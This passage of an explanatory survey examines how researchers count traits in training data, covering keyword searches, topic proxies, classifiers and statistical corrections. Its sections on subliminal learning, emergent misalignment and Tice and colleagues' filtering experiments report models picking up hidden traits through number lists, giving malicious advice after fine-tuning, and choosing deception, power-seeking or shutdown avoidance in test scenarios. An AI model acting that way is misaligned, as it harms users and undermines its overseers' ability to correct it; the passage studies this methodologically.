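Mun and colleagues tested the models by measuring the probability each one gave the feature in different contexts. If a model has learned the association, then compared with "airplanes are", it should give "fast" a higher probability after "airplanes with strong engines are", about the same probability after "red airplanes are", a lower one after "airplanes with broken engines are", and the lowest after "slow airplanes are". The score is the share of these comparisons that the model gets right.

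Measures of the training text correlated only weakly with this score. Across ten Pythia models and two Olmo 3 models, only two correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. PMI correlated at 0.13 with the score of the largest Pythia model, and the share of strengthening contexts correlated at 0.16 with the score of the larger Olmo 3 model. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between pairs. The share of repetition correlated negatively with the score in every model, but never significantly.

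In one suggestive case, models did badly on the fact that blueberries are rich in antioxidants, a pair with an unusually high PMI. Two thirds of the pair's excerpts were plain repetition, compared with a median of 0.7% across all pairs. A co-occurrence count would rank this association among the best supported in the corpus.

Errors in the labels may have hidden a stronger relationship, since the human reader disagreed with about one label in six. The study also probably missed many exceptions, because the shares cover only excerpts that contain both words, and a writer who mentions a small moose doesn't need the word "large". Or the mix of expressions may matter little compared with the other differences between scissors, blueberries and national stereotypes.

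Mun and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 68 million parameters, on simple children's stories mixed with stories about two invented categories, valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. The inserted stories appeared once per hundred training samples in every run, but their type varied. The model trained only on repetition kept the association 90% of the time through irrelevant changes, such as "short valins", but gave "poor" a higher probability when the valins had no money only 3% of the time. The model trained only on strengthening and weakening contexts raised the probability in that case 62% of the time, but kept the association through irrelevant changes only 35% of the time. The model trained only on exceptions kept it through irrelevant changes 17% of the time.

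This is better evidence than the correlations, because the amount of exposure was the same and only its form differed. But it covers only two invented categories, a handful of test sentences and very small models, and the reported error margins reflect variation between checkpoints, not between repeated training runs. A mixture of all types did best overall but passed only 51% of comparisons, about the rate expected from guessing, so the differences in overall score mean less than the large differences on particular comparisons. Those large differences are a problem for any single count, because two corpora with equal numbers of relevant stories produced models that had learned different things, and which model looked more successful depended on the test.

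### Subliminal learning

Every definition so far assumes that a careful reader could find the trait, or at least discussion of it, in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In one series of tests, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when asked about its favorite animal, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

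No reader, including the four researchers in the flattery example, would find a love of wolves expressed in these lists. Its true frequency is therefore zero under any definition that depends on what the text shows.

The lists do contain traces of the trait, in the few positions where teachers with different favorite animals would have chosen different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which stopping the student from learning at these positions, called divergence tokens, removed most of the effect. They made up about 10% of the data in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026). But a researcher can find them only by comparing several teachers with different traits, not by reading the numbers.

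Weckbecker and colleagues also tried data attribution, which estimates from a model's internal calculations how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behavior. In one model with a preference for dogs, the 10% of tokens with the highest scores produced as strong an effect as the whole dataset. The method worked less well for elephants, and scoring whole lists instead of single tokens was even less reliable. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, list scores were useless for every animal tested except dogs.

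Even a perfect attribution score couldn't serve as the measure of frequency, because it is derived from the behavior, and plotting the behavior against it would be circular. Where records exist, a researcher could instead count the lists each teacher wrote. This avoids the circularity but might still assign data to the wrong trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's lists often strengthen related traits as well as the teacher's own.

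Subliminal learning probably matters little for counts over pretraining text. The student and teacher have to share a base model, and a model at the start of pretraining has no such teacher. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The effect weakened when that set was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, as developers do in pretraining. It also largely disappeared when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. OpenAI's models show the effect reliably, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them, so outsiders can't check whether the effect depends on LoRA there too. The risk is greater in later stages of training, where developers often use text written by related models.

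### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the trait that the model ends up showing differs from the obvious peculiarity of its training text. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

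A set of bad tips on car repair would contain few or no malicious statements to count. A better definition of an expression is any answer that would harm the person who asked for help, which covers both the insecure code and the bad advice. Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect answers in the data, so a text-based count using this definition can detect the effect. The definition also has to include mild cases, because subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice. That difference may be partly due to the scoring, which excluded absurd answers, because models trained on blatant errors gave more of them.

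The broader definition was made with hindsight, and other results don't fit it. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and again found some emergent misalignment. Popular tastes had no such effect. Liking recorder solos harms no one, so a count of harmful answers in the training data would be zero. Tan and colleagues also found much less misalignment when every training example began with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", although the answers were unchanged and a count of harmful ones would be too. Their explanation is that the instruction accounts for the bad behavior, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

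The relevant text may be in the pretraining corpus. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In ordinary text, the pattern is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that fine-tuning draws on something the model had already learned from depictions of bad people. If so, Carla's rule, which counts what characters do, would be more relevant than David's.

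Other researchers dispute the persona account. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. Their answers in each role followed a different pattern from those of models trained on insecure code. If the persona account is wrong, it is unclear which depictions to count as expressions of the trait.

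Some of the variation also comes from the model itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same dataset, however researchers count expressions of the trait in it. Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment was much rarer when they trained models on text written by people. It occurred only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

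## Counting a trait by keywords or by topic

Researchers can't read ten billion documents to find flattery, even with an agreed definition. The easiest substitutes are to search for words associated with the trait or to count documents on a related subject. Haider (2026), writing about bias in the news, notes that keyword counts and topic models scale much better than reading but struggle with context. When these methods are used to measure traits, the errors can be very large, and their direction is often predictable.

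### What a keyword misses

A trait usually has several names, so a search for "flattery" misses passages that use only "sweet talk", "buttering up" or "sycophancy". A longer keyword list finds more passages, but each added word brings its own errors. For example, young people online call excessive praise "glazing". Adding that word would find writers the older words miss, but it would also match many pages about doughnuts, pottery and windows.

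Groups of writers also express the same trait in different words. "With the greatest respect" can open a rude sentence in a British courtroom, while a player on a gaming forum would put the same contempt another way. A keyword list tends to reflect the vocabulary of whoever wrote it. Two corpora with equal amounts of rudeness can therefore get very different counts because one has more court transcripts and the other more chat logs.

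Passages with no telltale word are probably the largest group that keyword counts miss. "I have read nearly everything on this subject, and nobody has put it the way you do" is flattering, but every word in it is ordinary. A doctor may show caution by adding a paragraph on side effects. A better keyword list can't solve this problem, because the words in these passages also appear in many documents that don't show the trait.

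Developers sometimes filter out a keyword before anyone counts it. The developers of C4, a corpus of 365 million documents, removed pages that contained any word from a list of obscene terms. A researcher who measured rudeness in C4 by counting swear words would find hardly any rudeness, although plenty of rude pages without swearing remain. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) argues that developers should document what is missing from such corpora as well as what they contain. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether a low keyword count means that the trait is rare or that the keyword was filtered out.

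### What a keyword wrongly includes

Suppose a researcher measures hedging, the habit of qualifying one's claims, by counting documents that contain "may", "might" or "perhaps". The search also flags documents whose authors use these words without hedging. "May" can name a month or give permission, as in "passengers may now board". "Perhaps" can appear in a refusal to hedge ("there is no perhaps about it"), in a reporter's quotation of a minister, or in a style guide's advice to delete the word.

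Some of these errors are fairly harmless in a comparison. Dates appear in all sorts of text, so the month probably adds a similar number of false matches to any two large web corpora. Text that condemns a trait is a bigger problem, because people condemn some traits far more often than others.

### Traits that people name and traits that they hide

The recall of a keyword search depends heavily on whether people name a trait while showing it. An apology usually contains "sorry" or "apologize" because saying the word is part of apologizing, and the same is true of thanks and congratulations. Flattery, condescension, manipulation and insinuation tend to fail if the speaker names them, so speakers rarely do. Hedging is somewhere in between, since people rarely name it but rely on a small set of words to do it.

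The names of hidden traits appear in text mostly when people complain about those traits in others. A customer might call a salesman "condescending" in a review, but the salesman is unlikely to describe himself that way. A search for the word therefore misses most condescending text and finds accusations of condescension instead.

A corpus might contain one million documents with an apology and another million with condescension. Searching for "sorry" and "apologize" finds 70% of the apologies, or 700,000. Searching for "condescending" and "patronizing" finds only 1% of the condescending documents, or 10,000, plus 90,000 in which someone complains about condescension, for a total of 100,000. If a model shows both traits equally strongly, it would seem to need only a seventh as much exposure to learn condescension as to learn apologizing.

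Error whose size depends on the trait in this way is called differential error. Keyword counts tend to make traits that aren't openly named look easy to learn and openly named traits look hard to learn.

The complaints make the undercount harder to notice. In the example, they raise the count for condescension tenfold, so it looks more plausible even though nine tenths of the items counted are complaints. They also make the count rise and fall with public concern. If complaints doubled while people were just as condescending as before, the count would rise from 100,000 to 190,000. A hidden trait is very likely to be undercounted, but with enough complaints it could be overcounted.

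### Captions that name their subject

Keyword counts have worked better in research on vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with captions. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated how often different kinds of object appear in this kind of data. They had a language model list synonyms for each object, searched the captions for all of them, and used a language model to discard captions where the word meant something else, such as "tiger" in a caption about Tiger Woods. With these corrected counts, models were still more accurate on more frequent objects. Models also recognized objects better when the researchers replaced the official name in the prompt with the synonym most common in the captions.

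Some captions don't match their pictures. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues searched the captions for each object's name, used an image-tagging program to look for the object in the picture, and counted only the pairs in which both methods found it. Model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of this count. The pattern was similar when they counted by captions or pictures alone, so ambiguous captions are unlikely to have produced it.

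These studies had two advantages that a study of traits lacks. People who caption a photograph of a tiger usually write "tiger", and researchers can also count tigers from the images themselves. A search for "flattery" and all its synonyms would miss a flattering letter, and there is no image to check instead.

### Counting documents on a topic

A topic label describes what a document is about. A program can assign one from the document's whole vocabulary, so a missing synonym matters less than in a keyword search. But documents about a trait such as flattery mostly discuss it, so counting by topic misses the letters, book blurbs and sales pages that flatter their readers but are about something else.

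Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are about flattery, and 10 of those also flatter someone. If 2% of the other 9,900 documents contain flattery, there are 208 flattering documents in total, or about 2.1%. The topic count gives 1%, which is within about a factor of two, even though the topic label finds only 10 of the 208 flattering documents (5% recall) and only 10% of the documents it selects contain flattery (10% precision). If newspapers then publish many articles about flattering chatbots, the topic count may double while the amount of flattery hardly changes.

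Traits of manner, such as hedging or bluntness, appear in text on many subjects, including recipes, bug reports and obituaries. A researcher could count documents on a subject where the trait is common, such as medicine for hedging, but this would measure how much medical text the corpus contains. A model also learns about drugs and diseases from medical text, and the researcher might mistake the effects of that knowledge for effects of hedging.

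Topic labels are more useful for opinions, because people rarely argue about gun control without mentioning guns, but the labels don't show which side a writer takes.

### Removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues also used a topic proxy. They studied misalignment, which in their tests includes deceiving people, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. To find out whether ordinary web text makes models more misaligned, they removed most of the text about AI from one model's training data.

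The filter excluded documents using a blocklist of 685 terms. Some terms were enough on their own, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the names of AI laboratories and safety organisations, and 151 general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". Other terms worked in pairs, so the filter excluded a document if it contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". The two words could be anywhere in the document, so the filter would exclude a review of a robot vacuum cleaner that mentions a dangerous staircase.

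The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data (about 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens) and 7.88% of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage that continues pretraining on more selected text. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered model trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, but more of its training text appeared twice.

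In scenarios based on articles, essays and podcasts, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. In scenarios based on a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%.

These differences are large, but the flagged set contains far more than stories about misbehaving machines. Tice and colleagues deliberately gave up precision for recall, and they don't report the precision. They had labelled 230 documents as showing AI or another non-human intelligence in conflict with people, and they designed the blocklist to catch all of them while flagging less than 10% of the training data. They had found most of these documents by searching for science-fiction terms or drawing on collections of writing about AI safety, so catching all of them doesn't guarantee high recall on stories that use other words.

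According to its appendix, the flagged documents mostly cover science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government affairs. More of them met the paired rule than any other rule, and the most common triggers include ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". Another common trigger was "MI" with "risk". The paper describes this pair as related to AI safety, but doctors use "MI" for a heart attack, and articles on heart attacks almost always use the word "risk". "Agents" with "risk" was also common, and that pair would match documents about insurance agents or chemical agents.

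The appendix prints three flagged documents that GPT-5.1 had also picked out in a separate analysis:

- a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI
- the opening of an article on six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid
- a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking, with a remark that humans would be in endless conflict with any equally intelligent species

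None of these excerpts shows an AI system misbehaving.

The filtering experiment therefore suggests that something in this broad set of documents raised the rate of misaligned choices. It can't show that negative portrayals of AI were responsible, because neutral text about AI or some of the unrelated documents may have had the same effect. Removing only the neutral AI text, or a random 9.3% of the corpus, from another model's training data would have helped separate these explanations.

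Filtering moved the rate of misaligned choices further below 50%, so the filtered model probably wasn't just guessing because it didn't understand questions about AI. Guessing would have moved the rate towards 50%. It is a greater concern for the unfiltered model, whose answers depended more on the order of the two options than the other models' did. The researchers tested both orders, so answering by position pulls the score towards 50%. They describe this bias as small, but it may account for part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. They also trained only one model for each condition, since a full run cost about $35,000.

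### Equal amounts of text about AI, opposite results

The models trained on synthetic stories are a better test of the topic proxy, because the researchers controlled what the added text contained. The table shows results for these models alongside the filtering results. Its second column estimates how much of each model's pretraining text the blocklist would flag, assuming it would flag all the synthetic documents.

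| Model | Pretraining text flagged as about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0% | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered | 9.3% | 45% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of bad behavior | about 10.2% | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of good behavior | about 10.2% | 9% | 6% |

Except in the last row, misalignment in the article scenarios rises with the amount of text about AI. The last model had by far the lowest rate of misaligned choices, 42 percentage points below the third model's. A topic count can't explain this difference because both models had the same amount of text about AI.

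It would also be hard to separate the two kinds of document by keyword here. Each article scenario had about 2,800 documents of either kind, and in the good stories the AI often considers a misaligned action before rejecting it, so words such as "deceive" would appear in both sets.

Removing the existing text about AI mattered much less once the good stories were present. When Tice and colleagues added the stories to the filtered corpus, the resulting model did only slightly better than the one trained on the unfiltered corpus with the same stories. This is hard to explain if the amount of text about AI drives the behavior. It fits better with the idea that models need examples of AI systems behaving well, which most web text doesn't provide.

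The timing of the stories also mattered. The researchers added them only during midtraining, or only in a final 1% of training. These models were trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as models given the stories throughout, yet the stories changed their choices more. A count that weights early and late documents equally doesn't reflect this difference.

After further training as chat assistants, the order of the models changed. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good stories. But the model given bad stories throughout pretraining now did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress in later training. Someone who counted the bad stories and tested only the finished assistants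 would have concluded that such stories reduce misalignment, while testing the base models on the article scenarios would have supported the opposite.

### Adding the side a document takes

Political studies address the problem of direction by finding documents on an issue and then judging which side each one takes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did this for 32 questions about U.S. Supreme Court cases from an existing opinion survey. For each case, they searched training corpora for a few terms for the subject and the names of the parties. The search for *Baze v. Rees*, a case about execution by lethal injection, used "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees".

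The language model Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, or marked it as unrelated. The researchers averaged the ratings for each case and compared them with the answers of eight models, which each answered every survey question 30 times. Two OLMo models had trained on one of these corpora, Dolma, which has about three trillion tokens. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with Dolma's average ratings at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of the people surveyed.

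Marking documents as unrelated removes many false matches, but the bigger problem is the relevant documents that the search missed. It returned so few matches that a document evidently had to contain all the terms, so a blog post against executions that didn't mention Baze or Rees would have been left out. The researchers also excluded documents of more than 4,000 words. For *McDonald v. Chicago*, a gun control case, this left 1,570 of 5,903 matches. They rated roughly 15,000 Dolma documents across all the cases, most of them presumably news and commentary about those cases. A model could have learned its view of the death penalty from a much wider range of text.

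Xu and colleagues average the ratings, so low recall does not bias the result if the search misses both sides equally. Whether it does is doubtful, because some of the keywords, such as "ballot harvesting" and "partial birth abortion", are terms favored by opponents of those practices. Defenders are more likely to write "ballot collection" or use the medical name of the procedure, so the search may have missed more of their documents.

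As a robustness check, the researchers repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the retrieved documents and found that the averages barely changed. This indicates that they had enough documents for a stable average, but it doesn't show how blog posts missed by the original search would affect that average, because none of those posts could be in the samples. The researchers acknowledge that other keywords could change the estimates.

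Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data is unknown. The researchers suggest that this is because large web corpora have similar leanings. If so, the correlation supports a general link between web text and model opinions, but provides little evidence about the effect of any particular corpus.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines C4 more broadly, covering 15 political topics instead of court cases, and has a language model rate documents from several political perspectives. The ratings lean left on social topics such as gender equality and abortion, and are fairly balanced on economic ones. The paper also reports evidence that these leanings carry over to models.

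A consultancy's summary of that study, OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, gives a correlation of 0.56 between C4 and the answers of Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B, which isn't statistically significant with 15 topics. It also reports that Llama leaned the same way as C4 on 87% of topics and Gemma on 80%. But C4 leaned towards support on 80% of the topics, so a model that agreed with every proposal would have matched it as often as Gemma did.

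Both studies examine only text about the issues they chose. A film review, a parenting column or a history of farming can have a political leaning without mentioning a court case or a contested policy. Neither method would count such text, even if it influences models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to classify a random sample of documents instead of selecting documents by keyword.

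Part of the leaning may also come from a later stage of training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that geopolitical bias, such as taking one country's side in a conflict, enters models after pretraining. On domestic policy, Ceron and colleagues find a strong link between training text and opinions in most base models, which have only been pretrained. Both results may be right, since they concern opinions on different subjects.

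Xu and colleagues tested only models that had been through the later stage. They searched two of the datasets from that stage and found no significant correlation with the models' answers. But their keyword search found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one dataset and 10 in the other. Thousands of examples of how to answer a sensitive question could affect a model's opinion on lethal injection without mentioning it, and a keyword search would count none of them.

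## Counting a trait with a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "flattering" or "not flattering", to a whole passage. It may be a small model trained on labelled examples or a large language model prompted with a definition of the trait. Because it uses the whole passage, it can identify a flattering letter that contains no telltale word, so its recall can be much higher than that of a keyword search. For a rare trait, however, false positives are a bigger problem than missed expressions.

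### What a classifier flags

The flagged documents come from two groups. The classifier flags a fraction of the documents that express the trait, equal to its recall. It also flags a fraction of all the other documents, equal to its false-positive rate. The first group makes up a share f of the corpus and the second a share 1 − f, so the expected proxy count is:

f-hat = recall × f + false-positive rate × (1 − f)

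Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the documents that show a trait (its recall) and 0.5% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). On a test set in which half the documents show the trait, its precision would be over 99%. The table shows the results, per million documents, of using such a classifier to count four traits in a corpus.

| True frequency f | Documents with the trait | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Proxy count f-hat | Precision |
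|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 1.30% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,995 | 0.58% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 5,000 | 0.51% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 5,000 | 0.50% | 0.16% |

The first trait is a thousand times as common as the last, but its proxy count is only 2.6 times as high. Wrong flags keep every count at or above about 0.5%, and the counts for the two rarest traits are almost exactly that. Those two counts are therefore almost useless for estimating how common the traits are, and a curve plotted against such counts would be badly distorted.

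The same classifier undercounts common traits. If 20% of documents showed a trait, it would flag 16.4%. This classifier switches from overcounting to undercounting at a frequency of about 2.4%, where it wrongly flags as many documents as it misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same switch for language models that label content that breaks a platform's rules.

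### Correcting the count

A researcher who knows the recall and the false-positive rate can solve the formula for f:

f = (f-hat − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to correct the results of screening tests. For the second trait in the table, it gives (0.5795% − 0.5%) / 0.795 = 0.1%, which is the trait's true frequency.

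The correction works well for common traits. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in skills for AI agents, and it flagged 26.1% of them. In a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier caught 52 of the 63 flawed ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 sound ones. The corrected estimate is 26.5%, close to the raw figure. But if only 0.1% of skills had been flawed, the same classifier would still have flagged about 5.9%. In that case, if it had wrongly flagged 7 sound skills in the validation set instead of 8, the corrected estimate would have risen by almost a percentage point, more than nine times the true figure.

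For a rare trait, the top of the fraction is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in the false-positive rate can be larger than the difference itself. In the example where the trait's true frequency is 0.01%, the classifier flags 0.508% of documents. If the researcher thinks the false-positive rate is 0.45% when it is really 0.5%, she gets an estimate of 0.073%, about seven times the true value. If she thinks it is 0.55%, she gets −0.053%, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that negative estimates are common in practice. They also object that the correction treats the error rates as known exactly, when researchers have only estimated them from data.

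*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when a classifier barely beats chance. The problem here is different. The denominator is 0.795, so a researcher who checked only for a weak classifier would find nothing wrong.

One or two validation cases can greatly change a corrected estimate, as a medical example shows. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of pregnant participants in an East African survey had HIV. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths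 of the variance comes from the small number of uninfected people in the validation study. If the test had misclassified none of those 32 people instead of one, the estimate would have been about 5.6%. If it had misclassified two, the estimate would have been negative.

### A thousand documents without an error

Someone counting flattery could check many more than 32 documents. Suppose she reads 1,000 documents that contain no flattery and finds that the classifier flagged none of them. The false-positive rate could still be above zero, because a classifier with a low rate can easily make no mistakes on 1,000 documents. If the rate is q, the probability of no errors is (1 − q)^1000, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%. Her check therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones.

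Suppose the classifier has a recall of 0.8 and flags 0.2% of the corpus. The true frequency is 0.25% if the false-positive rate is zero, but zero if that rate is 0.2%. Her 1,000 documents are compatible with both false-positive rates, so a corpus of ten billion documents could contain 25 million flattering documents or none at all.

Reading more documents improves her estimate of the false-positive rate only slowly. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, she would have to read about 300,000 documents without finding an error. If the rate is really 0.5%, as in the table, she would need to read about 50 million to estimate it with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, and after reading that many she could almost count the trait without the classifier.

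Most published work on these corrections concerns much more common categories. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares six estimators in simulations, but the rarest label it simulates applies to 10% of cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) studies a rare category, mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes. It concludes that the corrected count is meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case. It therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by an initial screen, about 78% of which are true cases. This makes the calculation stable, but the estimate covers only the reports that passed the screen. Someone counting a trait could likewise estimate precision directly by reading a sample of the flagged documents, although recall would remain unknown.

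### Choosing a threshold

Many classifiers produce a score, and the researcher decides how high it must be for a document to count as having the trait. A stricter threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate, and this tradeoff is usually worthwhile for a rare trait.

Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the recall of the classifier in the table from 0.8 to 0.3 and its false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.005%. The proxy counts for the four traits become 0.305%, 0.035%, 0.008% and 0.0053%. The thousandfold range in true frequency now shrinks to 58-fold in the counts, rather than 2.6-fold, even though the classifier misses 70% of the true expressions. The rarest trait is still overcounted about fivefold. The third trait's count is close to its true frequency of 0.01% only by coincidence, since more than 60% of the passages flagged for it are false positives.

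Developers often choose the threshold that gives the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on their test data. The lenient threshold scores 0.89 and the strict one 0.46 when half the test documents show the trait, but the scores fall to 0.03 and 0.33 when only one document in 10,000 does. Developers who use the balanced test data would therefore choose the wrong threshold for counting a rare trait on the web.

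Strict thresholds tend to keep blatant expressions of a trait and lose subtle ones, which a single recall figure doesn't show. Condescension is often subtler than insults, so a stricter threshold will probably reduce its count more than the count of insults and make condescension look easier to learn than it is.

A count near zero also doesn't prove that a trait is absent. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model used to check AI agents that handle transactions recognized only about a fifth of the known fault patterns, and in one test it flagged nothing. The correction doesn't help in that case, because a classifier with low recall can return zero whether faults are rare or fairly common.

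### Error rates from another kind of text

All these calculations assume that the error rates measured on test documents also hold for the corpus, but for web text they often don't. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, ran into this problem when they tried to collect web text in a thousand languages. One of their classifiers, which covered 224 languages, had a median F1 score of 96.8% on held-out text. But when they ran it on about 100 billion web documents, only about 5% of the text it collected for many of the less common languages was in the right language.

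Part of the reason is that these languages are rare on the web. Caswell and colleagues calculate that, for a language found on one page in ten million, even a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce a collection with less than 0.1% of its pages in that language.

The web also contained kinds of text that the test data did not. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, an East African language, was English sentences that repeated the word "essay", whose letter sequences are common in Oromo. The text labelled as Varhadi included many badly encoded PDF files. Nigerian Pidgin was hard to separate from English because the two are similar and English is much more common. The researchers raised the median precision from 5.5% to 71.2% with word lists and a better classifier, but only after people had looked at what the first classifier collected.

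Language is a favorable case because a fluent reader can nearly always tell which language a sentence is in. Common lookalikes are harder to exclude for traits. Sincere praise is a common lookalike of flattery, much as English is of Nigerian Pidgin. A classifier tested on flattering letters and recipes will have a very low false-positive rate, but the rate will rise when it is used on wedding speeches and product reviews.

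A false-positive rate is therefore an average over the non-examples in the test set, and recall is an average over the examples, so both can change between corpora. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects GPT-5.4's labels on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, using error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes the same error rates for all the pairs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends drawing the validation documents by the same random procedure as the documents in the count, so that the error rates describe the right population. Even then, if a trait occurs in one document in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one example, which is far too few to estimate recall.

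The proxy count provides a check on the classifier's false-positive rate with no extra work. The share of documents flagged is a weighted average of the recall and the false-positive rate, so as long as the classifier does better than chance, its false-positive rate on the corpus can't be higher than that share.

### Political leaning in OLMo's training data

Ceron and colleagues use a classifier to count political leaning, which is common enough that the method has a reasonable chance of working. In their 2025 paper, they labelled about 300,000 random documents from OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus, 200,000 from its midtraining data and about half a million from later stages. A revised version in 2026 covers Dolma 3 and three other pretraining corpora, as well as two datasets from Olmo 3's later training. The classifier labels each document left, right or neutral. Neutral includes documents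 with no political content and political ones with no clear leaning.

Labelling 100,000 documents took about a day on one large graphics processor, so labelling ten billion would take more than 270 years on the same hardware. A sample is good enough for a trait that appears in several percent of documents. For a trait with a true frequency of 0.001%, a sample of 300,000 would contain about three expressions, and the classifier in the table would wrongly flag about 1,500 documents.

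Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. In the revised paper, the left-to-right ratio ranges from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining corpora and is 4.47 and 6.29 in the two later datasets. For Dolma 3 it is 1.77, with about 6% of documents labelled left or right. In the 2025 version, the ratio was about 2.8 for OLMo 2's main corpus. The researchers changed both the classifier and the corpus between these two measurements, so the drop from 2.8 to 1.77 may not reflect a difference in the text.

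The revised paper combines the labels of two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. In tests on hand-labelled news articles, each model alone found only about half of the left-leaning ones. The researchers therefore counted an article as left or right if either model labelled it that way and the other labelled it neutral. This rule works like a more lenient threshold. It raised recall to 0.59 for left-leaning articles and 0.75 for right-leaning ones, but it also raised the share of neutral articles wrongly labelled as partisan from 9–10% to 14%.

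The prompt may contribute to these errors. It lists "death tax" as a sign of right-leaning text and "estate tax" as a sign of left-leaning text, but "estate tax" is also the ordinary name of the tax. The classifier might therefore label an accountant's web page as left-leaning, the kind of keyword error that classifiers are supposed to avoid.

Because the classifier misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, the true imbalance is probably larger than the measured one, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing each count by the classifier's recall for that class corrects for recall alone. With recall measured on news articles, this correction raises the left-to-right ratio for Dolma 3 from 1.77 to about 2.25. The researchers also tested the classifier on documents from the pretraining data itself, where the two recalls were closer together, and the corrected ratio is then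 about 1.94. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in both cases, but the size of the imbalance depends on which test set is used to measure recall.

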